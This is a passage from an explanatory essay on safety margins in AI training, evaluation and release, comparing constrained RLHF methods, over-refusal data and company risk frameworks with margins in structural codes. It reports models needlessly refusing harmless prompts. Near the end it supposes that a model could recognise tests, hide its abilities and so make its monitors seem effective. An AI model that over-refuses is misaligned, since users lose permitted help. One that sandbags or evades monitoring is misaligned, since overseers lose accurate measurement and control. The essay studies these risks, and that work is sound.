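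Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They instead required the average cost plus a constant d to be at most zero. The developer picks this constant, which serves as a safety margin, by hand, and it does not depend on how uncertain the cost estimates are. During training, the weight on cost adjusts in response to violations, as in Zuo and colleagues' algorithm. After three rounds with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts had fallen from 53% to 2.5%. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

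Like the limits on expected cost described earlier, the limit in Safe RLHF applies to an average, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Safe RLHF also makes no allowance for error in the estimated average.

### How HC-RLHF sets its margin

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such an allowance. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside for a final test and trains on the rest. Training maximises the estimated reward subject to

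mean cost + K(δ) × S ≤ τ

where S is the standard deviation of the cost across answers, τ is the limit, and δ is the probability of failure that the developer will accept. The reward has no matching term. Training does penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point, as RLHF usually does, because a model that chases a learned reward too hard begins to write worse answers. But the size of that penalty does not depend on how uncertain the reward is.

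The multiplier is

K(δ) = ρ₁ t_B/√B + ρ₂ t_n/√n

The average of B independent costs has a standard error of S/√B. The factor t_B is the number of standard errors to add so that the true average stays below the result with probability 1 − δ. It is about 1.28 for large samples when δ is 0.1. B is the number of answers in one training batch, so the B term allows for error in the average computed during training. The n term does the same for the n prompts in the final test, and leaves room for the margin that the test will add. The coefficients ρ₁ and ρ₂ enlarge both allowances, because training compares many versions of the model on the same data, and the version that looks safest may have scored well partly by luck. Chittepu and colleagues set the coefficients to 4 and 2 by trial.

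They used 4,000 test prompts, a δ of 0.1, and batches of 32 answers on each of four processors. If B counts all 128 answers, K is 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50. With a standard deviation of 10, the average cost during training would then have to stay 5 units below the limit, and the small batch would account for more than nine tenths of that margin.

The standard deviation also changes how much each answer counts. The formula for the training signal implies that an answer x standard deviations above the average cost is penalized more than an average answer, by an amount proportional to x + Kx²/2. When K is 0.5, this expression equals 1.25 for an answer one standard deviation above the average and 3 for an answer two above, so training penalizes the most harmful answers most heavily. Unusually harmless answers also widen the spread, so at this value of K, making an answer more than two standard deviations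 safer than average brings no further benefit.

After training, the model answers the held-out prompts. The algorithm adds t_n × S/√n to the mean harm score of the answers and returns the model only if the total is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to an earlier model. Suppose the mean is 0.5 below the limit and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 prompts the algorithm adds 0.2, so the model passes, but with 100 prompts it adds 1.3, so the model fails.

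The proof that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ uses only this test. The algorithm can return a model whose true average is over the limit only if the upper bound is below that average, which happens with probability at most δ when the bound is valid. The margin in training doesn't strengthen this guarantee, but it helps produce models that pass, since a model trained to sit exactly on the limit would fail the test about nine times in ten.

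### What the guarantee covers

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the allowed failure rate δ set to 0.1, and never got an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 safe runs in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the claim that the method stays within its limit. But every candidate passed the final test, so these trials could not show how reliably the test rejects an unsafe model.

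Another experiment used HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters under limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. With only one trial at each limit, the results give little evidence of how often either method would fail.

A GPT-4 model (GPT-4o mini, according to the paper's appendix) also compared the two Llama models' answers to 100 prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful 55 times and the Safe RLHF answer 30 times, with 15 ties. For harmlessness, the count was 46 to 29, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally harmless, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A Qwen model gave similar counts, 57 to 29 for helpfulness and 49 to 33 for harmlessness.

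The gain in helpfulness is surprising, because a stricter cost limit can only remove options and so cannot raise the highest achievable reward. HC-RLHF used a different training algorithm from the original Safe RLHF, which may explain the gain. The judge may also have contributed, because one that partly conflates helpfulness with harmlessness will tend to rate safer answers as more helpful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-4o mini's ratings of the two qualities, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models.

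HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the average output of the learned cost model. If that model rates a fluent answer with the wrong dose as harmless, HC-RLHF will accept such answers. More test prompts won't help, because they reduce sampling error but don't correct the cost model's mistakes. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used to set the zero point. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, because rankings don't tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

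The guarantee also holds only if people keep sending the same kinds of prompts as before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. "No Solution Found" also counts as safe by definition, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy the guarantee. The fallback may be worse than the model that failed. Dai and colleagues' starting model, for instance, gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts.

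HC-RLHF limits only the average harm over all answers, whereas a structural code applies its reliability index, β, to each beam. Setting δ to 0.1 allows a 10% chance that the average exceeds the limit. This corresponds to a β of 1.28, which is below even the European target of 1.5 for minor damage such as cracked partitions.

### Where later designs put the margin

Dai and colleagues adjust the weight on cost throughout training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix it in advance. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

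average reward − λ × (average cost above the limit)

and charges nothing while the average is within the limit. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to R. The best policy within the limit pays no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit by v can win only if its extra reward is at least λv. That extra reward is at most R, so v is at most R/λ. With R at 10 and λ at 100, the average cost can exceed the limit by no more than 0.1. (If rewards can be as low as −R, the same argument needs twice the penalty.) This bounds the overshoot but puts no distance between the system and the limit, and a developer who wants a margin must set a stricter limit. In practice Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ, which they chose by experiment.

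Much of CS-RLHF's caution comes from how its training data was labeled. The researchers marked an answer as unsafe if it contained anything that could help a malicious person, whatever the user seemed to want. They trained their cost model on these labels, without the rankings that they blame for errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. Five answers to one prompt provide five labels but ten pairs to rank, and ranking two harmless answers raises the cost assigned to the slightly worse one.

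Their tests suggest that the older cost model greatly overestimated harm. Human reviewers judged at least 714 of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers safe, whereas Safe RLHF's own cost model rated only 94 as safe. It even gave an unsafe score to an answer that called social engineering dangerous and told the user not to attempt it. Dai and colleagues had measured 86% accuracy for their cost model on their own data, so the measured accuracy depends heavily on the test set. A cost model that overestimates harm adds an unintended safety margin, and a developer who adds K standard deviations to its estimates is adding a second margin on top of the first.

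Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim the margin at the worst answers. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and of the starting model's answers, then compares them quantile by quantile. If Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the costs that a share q of the old and new answers stay below, RAD requires

∫ w(q) max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The margin κ is the required improvement, and the weights w determine which answers count toward it. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, while a variant called CVaR gives weight only to the most harmful answers. Because the formula compares two models on the same scale, adding a constant to every cost does not affect the comparison, which removes one of HC-RLHF's difficulties. But a model that improves on a very harmful starting model may still be harmful.

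The formula ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose half of the old answers score −10 for harm and half score 10, while half of the new answers score −40 and half score 15. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which meets a κ of 10 even though the harmful half has become more harmful. With all the weight on the harmful half, the improvement is zero and the model fails. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ if no quantile gets worse, and report that any worsening usually shrinks towards zero during training.

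The RAD experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a κ of 10 and measured safety with the cost model. The CVaR variant gave safe answers to 97% of prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF. Three other variants that emphasise harmful answers reached 96% and stayed about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Equal weights gave 92%, and a variant that uses a single quantile gave 88%, so comparing whole distributions did not by itself make the model safer than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o mini chose the CVaR variant over Safe RLHF in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF in 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

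LARA, the July 2026 method that supplied the correlations above, leaves the language model unchanged. In the simplest form of LARA, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the system sends the one with the highest value of reward − λ × cost. If one answer has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and another has a reward of 6 and a cost of 1, the system sends the first when λ is 0.4 and the second when λ is 0.6. A hospital and a novelist could use the same model with different values of λ.

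The average cost falls as λ rises, so a short search on a small set of prompts finds the lowest λ that meets the limit. At that value the estimated average equals the limit, so the true average will exceed it about half the time if the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the search on resampled prompts and using one of the higher λ values it produces, but they do not analyse how much protection this gives. In their experiment with a Llama model, the search gave a λ of 0.6. Raising it to 2.0 made the answers less helpful and only slightly less harmful, as measured by separate reward and cost models.

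| Method | What it limits | Margin before the limit | Allowance for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | A constant, d | None |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost | K(δ) standard deviations in training, then a test | Built in |
| CS-RLHF | Average cost | None, but a fixed charge beyond the limit | None |
| RAD | Cost relative to the starting model | κ, aimed at chosen quantiles | None |
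| LARA | Average cost | None by default | Optional, through a higher λ |

None of the five methods is designed to lower its reward estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. The methods differ in how conservatively they estimate harm, and only HC-RLHF bases its margin on a stated probability of failure.

### The price in needless refusals

The easiest way for a model to lower its harm score is to refuse requests, so a larger margin on harm makes it refuse harmless requests more often.

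A hypothetical filter blocks any answer whose predicted harm score is above a cutoff. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless answers and 3 for harmful ones. A cutoff of 2 lets through 16% of the harmful answers and blocks 2.3% of the harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff to 1 lets through only 2.3% of the harmful answers but blocks 16% of the harmless ones. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the lower cutoff stops another 136 harmful answers per million and blocks about 136,000 more harmless ones. By the quantile argument given earlier, the lower cutoff is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal.

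Current models rarely refuse questions on some subjects and often refuse them on others. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, found explicit refusals in 0.06% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and none in those from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no useful information, so a vague answer that suggested seeing a doctor would not count.

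*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares six recent models on several sets of harmless prompts. On XSTest, an older set of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, the models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused 15% to 45%. The study also separates refusals by the model from blocks by a filter around it. On another hard set, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A looser cost limit in training would not have removed the filter's blocks, which made up nearly three quarters of the total.

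Filters can make a model almost useless for a particular job. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%. The newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%. Restrictions on cyberattack content accounted for 99.4% of these refusals. Fable 5 scored 37% on the items it answered, or about 7% overall if refusals count as failures.

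Some refusals seem to depend on a prompt's wording, although a safety margin should at least depend on harm. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure outcome. In one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure outcome came first. Opus 5 refused none of the study's questions. The researchers could not find the cause because the safety filter's refusals include no explanation.

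A low refusal rate can also mean that a model has weak safeguards. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biology prompts, therefore began with 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused at most 1.3% of the time, so their willingness to answer harmless biology questions is not evidence of good judgement.

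### A limit on false refusals

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) studied *steering vectors*, which are lists of numbers that developers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour without retraining it. A vector meant to make a model more open to correction can also make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Li and Kasneci set a limit on needless refusals while trying to improve safety.

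CAST looks for the part of a steering vector that weakens refusals and removes it. It makes the model as likely as possible to refuse harmful requests, subject to two limits. The new vector must keep most of the intended effect on behaviour, and it must not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests than it was without steering. As in Safe RLHF, each limit has a weight that rises when the model breaks that limit.

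The researchers removed the limits one at a time, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the vector for openness to correction. The figures are percentage-point changes from the model without steering.

| Version | Successful attacks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | +18.4 | −1.8 |
| CAST with both limits | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Without the limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +13.2 |
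| Without either limit | −0.7 | +50.4 |

With both limits, CAST removed most of the damage without adding any false refusals. Dropping the limit on false refusals cut successful attacks by another 1.4 points but raised false refusals by 15 points. Without that limit, an algorithm optimized only to reduce harm would have produced these extra refusals, however bad they were for users.

The limit on false refusals relies on an estimate and has no margin for error. Li and Kasneci allowed no increase, but during training they estimated false refusals from the probability of typical refusal words in the first four tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. In their tests on XSTest, false refusals were up to 3.2 points higher than without steering. A developer could treat this error as HC-RLHF treats cost, by adding K standard deviations to the estimated rate of false refusals and testing the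 result on held-out harmless prompts.

If a developer sets a limit on each kind of error, there may be no model that meets both. Suppose the developer of the invented filter allows it to let through at most 3% of harmful answers and block at most 5% of harmless ones. Meeting the limit on harm requires a cutoff of about 1.1 or lower, which blocks at least 13% of harmless answers, so no cutoff meets both limits. If a better cost model raised the average harmful score from 3 to 4, a cutoff of 2.1 would meet the limit on harm and block only 1.7% of harmless answers.

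## Safety margins in model evaluation and release

Developers usually decide whether to release a trained model by testing what it can do and comparing the result with a capability threshold. A model below the threshold needs only ordinary protections. If the model is above it, the developer must either add stronger safeguards and check that they work, or withhold it.

Suppose a company tests a model on problems that arise in growing a dangerous virus and sets 60% correct as the threshold for stronger safeguards. The model scores 50%, but the testers may have failed at *elicitation* (drawing out a model's full ability), and better tools may soon raise the score. The company could allow for this by adding 15 points to the score or by lowering the threshold to 45%. These rules are equivalent, and under either one the model needs stronger safeguards. The margin becomes 30 points if the testing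 team adds the points and the release team also lowers the threshold, and there is no margin if each team leaves the job to the other. Structural codes allow similar confusion, since part of a beam's margin lies in the choice of nominal strength and part in the safety factor.

An engineer can add a little steel to carry a little more load, whereas AI companies usually attach a fixed set of safeguards to each threshold. A model just above a threshold therefore gets the same safeguards as one far above it. A small measurement error can change which safeguards a model gets if the model is near a threshold, but it hardly matters otherwise.

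### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes a safety margin part of this decision. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act's obligations are binding, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is one of these. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

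Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, includes the rule on margins, Measure 4.1. It has three steps:

1. For each risk, the company defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. (For some less prominent risks the company may use another criterion.)
2. The company explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why this method works.
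3. The company applies the tiers with a safety margin.

If a risk is unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the company to fix the problem before going ahead. The second condition provides a safety margin in time.

The safety margin itself must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three places.

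| Source of uncertainty | Examples in the Code | Counterpart in a structural code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk sources | Capabilities improve after the assessment | Load |
| Risk assessments | Weak elicitation, or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments | Error in the engineer's calculations |
| Mitigations | People circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards | Resistance |

The row for assessments resembles the extra factor of 1.1 for errors of analysis in the 1978 American steel proposals. The row also mentions past accuracy, and a company could measure this by recording what each assessment concluded, comparing it with what people later found the model could do, and calculating how much assessments tend to underestimate models. Engineers similarly compare a design formula with test results.

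The Code gives no formula for calculating the margin, no separate factors and no target like β. It requires the margin to be appropriate, which allows a larger one where the consequences are worse but does not specify how much larger.

This matters even for a company that wants to use numbers. Suppose each of the three sources is uncertain by a factor of 2 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the errors are independent, and the company wants a total margin of two standard deviations. The combined standard deviation is √3 times that of one source, so the total margin is a factor of about 11, or about 2.2 for each source. A second company might cover each source separately with two standard deviations, for a total margin of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Both companies could say they had considered all three sources. A third might use no numbers, because Measure 3.4 allows risk estimates in words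 such as "moderate". The smallest margin it could express would be a whole step on the scale.

However, Measure 4.1 treats harm and usefulness unequally. It requires a margin on risk but not on the model's performance, and it has no provision for great usefulness to offset an unacceptable risk. The Code's recitals mention benefits only when encouraging safeguards that reduce a danger such as biological weapons without losing useful medical abilities.

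### Reporting the margin

Under Measure 7.2, a company must report why it considers the risks acceptable, give details of its safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 also requires it to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model with its abilities fully drawn out. This comparison separates the hazard from the safeguards, so a reader could in principle see how much of the margin depends on each.

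The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, receives the reports without redactions unless national security law requires them. It is unclear whether any company has published a margin as a number.

The public documents closest to such reports come from companies' own policies, and they grade risk in words. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that hidden, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One reader might take these phrases to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that safeguards stop the harm, which leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe. Another might read them as 1% and 75%, which leaves 0.25%. The same wording can therefore support estimates that differ by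 a factor of eight, which is more than many safety margins would cover.

Verbal risk ratings also make it hard to tell how fast a safety margin is shrinking. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's lessons for cybersecurity. That change might have used up most of the margin if each step on the scale were a tenfold increase in risk, but it would be minor if each step were a doubling.

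The same blog post mentions that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (filters that look for dangerous content) and, in retrospect, rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as worse. Anyone calculating the safety margin during those months would have counted protection from the filters that was partly missing. A larger allowance for clever attackers would not necessarily have covered that mistake.

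Assessments can be wrong in simpler ways too. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument from February 2026 that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

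In a small survey, one missing answer can change the result. Suppose 20 staff members are asked whether a model could replace a researcher, and 19 say no and one does not reply. Counting the missing answer as a no gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 14% on the share of such staff who would say yes. Counting it as a yes, the pessimistic choice, raises the bound to 22%.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence indicated that the model could not automate any key field. That evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model doing such work. The risk may well have been as low as Anthropic said, but the published assessment did not reliably measure how far the model was from the threshold.

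### Buffers in developers' frameworks

Some companies have stated margins more precisely in their policies. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic measured growth in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase, and set its warning level so that a model at that level would need a sixfold increase to become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore grow by a factor of 4 before the next, leaving a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 to cover mistakes in the test itself.

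That is an explicit factor on the hazard side, with a stated inspection interval. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and better tools can improve a model without more training, so the first policy also required tests every three months. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger, lengthened the time between scheduled tests to six months, and added an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round.

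Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds a buffer into its test results. It defines critical capability levels, and its February 2025 version adds an *alert threshold* for each early-warning test, chosen to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next tests. The first version, in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, and that the company had sped up work on safeguards in response. An alert threshold can thus give engineers time to strengthen safeguards. How much time depends on the distance between the threshold and the critical level, for which the framework gives no general number.

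OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels. Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework also sets indicator scores for automated tests, and a model that exceeds one needs closer study. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High for biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

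Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In effect, both companies acted on an upper bound for capability instead of the best estimate. Neither company stated a confidence level for its decision, so the size of the margin depends on what evidence a company would accept as ruling out the danger. A company that wants 99% confidence will apply the safeguards earlier than one that accepts 80%.

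Such a rule also becomes less informative as models improve. If every new model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can't rule anything out, and the company has to apply the stronger safeguards each time. The release decision then depends on whether those safeguards work. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the new version drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

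### A factor for growth after testing

Test results go out of date, and for one widely used measure we can calculate how quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

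If a quantity doubles every T months, a result that is t months old is too low by a factor of

2^(t/T)

With T = 3.6 and t = 6, the factor is 2^1.67, or about 3.2. It is 1.8 for a test three months old and about 10 for one a year old. To keep the factor below 1.5, a company would have to repeat the test about every two months.

The rate describes successive models, so it does not mean that a single released model will manage tasks three times as long after six months. A fixed model improves only when somebody trains it further, gives it better tools or lets it use more computing power per task. The factor of 3.2 applies when a company uses old results to judge its newest models, including those it runs internally before release. This matters for Measure 7.6 of the Code, which requires a company to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, except when a model's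 abilities have not changed. The company must update the report sooner if events undermine the original justification.

Multiplying by 3.2 updates an old estimate to the best current one, which isn't pessimistic in itself. Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 40 hours, and six months ago the newest model tested had a horizon of 10 hours. The best estimate for today is about 32 hours, below the threshold. But if the doubling time is 3 months, today's horizon is exactly 40 hours. The safety margin has to cover this uncertainty about growth as well as the growth the company expects.

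A small error in the pace becomes a large error in the factor, because the pace is in the exponent. A company that set its factor when the doubling time was 7.2 months would have allowed a factor of 1.8 for six months. If the pace were twice as fast, the correct factor would be about 3.2, and if it were three times as fast, about 5.7.

The pace may also keep rising. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI's help with research could compound, with each improvement in the models speeding up the next. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the six-month factor would rise only from 3.2 to 3.3, but the one-year factor would rise from 10 to more than 14. Frequent testing therefore protects better than applying a large factor to an old test, because it relies less on a forecast.

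### Why this is not a factor on harm

The harm from a longer horizon depends on whether a dangerous project was previously beyond the model, how many people attempt it, and what safeguards are in place, so a horizon 3.2 times as long does not imply 3.2 times as much harm. As an invented example, suppose a model with a 50% horizon of h hours completes a task of L hours with probability 1/(1 + L/h). The table shows the effect of increasing h from 10 to 32 hours.

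| Length of the harmful task | Chance of success at first | Chance of success six months later | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 97% | 1.07 |
| 20 hours | 33% | 61% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 hours | 1.0% | 3.1% | 3.1 |

The short task was already easy, so growth adds little danger. For the longest task, the chance rises almost as fast as the horizon, and it could rise faster. If the formula used the square of L/h, the chance would go from 0.01% to 0.1%. The same growth in capability can therefore require almost no extra margin for one harm and a large extra margin for another.

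The same multiple of a time horizon can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fixed growth factor is less misleading for recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes, but the same factor would represent a different change in difficulty for an older or weaker model.

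Performance on test tasks may also differ from performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the comparison is fair, this gap is about ten times as large as the six-month growth factor and runs in the opposite direction, because the extrapolated lengths would overstate performance at work.

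A company should be cautious about counting that gap as a safety margin. Work inside a company is messy, and an employee needs a result that is right most of the time, whereas a criminal can often try again after a failure and may need only one success. The discount that applies to ordinary work may therefore be much too large for misuse, and a company would have to measure it separately for each kind of harm.

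### When the estimate sits on the threshold

Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra, a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects its own overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In November 2026, METR published a detailed assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

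The threshold is 2, which is also about the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale. Whether Anthropic has crossed it therefore depends on how pessimistic an estimate the rule uses, and Cotra's description of the threshold does not specify this. If a company acted on its best estimate, it would find that it was about as likely to have crossed the threshold as not. If it acted on the upper end of an interval this wide, it would have counted the threshold as crossed once its best estimate reached about 1.3. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic already had.

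In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low, though it is useful only if the company recognises it in time.

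How early to act depends on the response. If crossing the threshold only leads to more tests and a longer report, a false alarm does little harm, and the quantile rule favours acting on the upper end of the interval. If it means halting a training run, a false alarm does more harm, and the company may reasonably wait for stronger evidence. Outsiders can't easily check the judgement in this case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Cotra, as well as METR's reasons for thinking that automation explains most of the continuing speed-up.

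### A margin that depends on limited capability

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but the evidence for it came mostly from the hazard side, from the models' limited capabilities more than from safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

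The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages. It removed none, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's check.

A roof of unknown strength is safe in a winter without snow, but that is little evidence that it will be safe the next year. With a model, the load is the harm expected without any safeguards, and it is likely to grow. If that harm started at a tenth of the acceptable limit and doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's task measure, it would reach the limit in about twelve months, even if nobody changed the threshold or made a mistake. The harm may not grow at that rate.

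The better safeguards work, the more they would extend that time. If they stopped 90% of the harm, they would add another factor of ten and another twelve months. If monitoring stopped only half, it would add a factor of two, or 3.6 months. A developer that hasn't reliably measured its safeguards can't tell which of these is closer to the truth, so it can't tell when it needs to slow down.

The evidence about hazards may weaken at the same time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A saturated test gives a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. The limitations Anthropic lists for its case include the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that abilities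 change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

If a model recognised a test and hid what it can do, its measured capability would be too low, and the monitors would appear to work because the model had not tried to evade them. Because both errors share a cause, the margin would have to be larger. Attacks on the monitors by paid testers, or by a model trained for the purpose, would still show how well they work, whatever the released model seems inclined to do.

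A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it to the public. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. Regular assessments would catch unreleased models and changes in monitoring, and each growth factor would have to cover a known number of months.

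## Setting the size of each factor

The growth factor of 3.2 comes from a measured doubling time, but most margins in AI companies' policies have no published calculation behind them. The margins in building codes once had none either, but in 1980 the National Bureau of Standards showed how it had calculated its proposed load factors.

### Calibration against accepted designs

Engineers call this process *calibration*. The Bureau carried it out in four steps:

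1. Collect statistics on each load and each kind of strength, including the mean, the spread and the shape of the distribution.
2. Design typical beams, columns and walls by the existing codes, and calculate the reliability index β of each.
3. Choose a target β for each combination of loads, close to what accepted designs already achieve.
4. Find the load and resistance factors that keep designs as near the target as possible.

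The existing designs turned out to be very uneven. Their β ran from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. One brick wall had a β of 7.4 if somebody inspected the work and 4.7 if nobody did. But many beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3, and engineers generally agreed that such designs were satisfactory. The drafters chose these targets:

| Loads | Target β | Failure probability for normal variables |
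|---|---|---|
| Dead load with live load or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Dead and live load with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Dead and live load with earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

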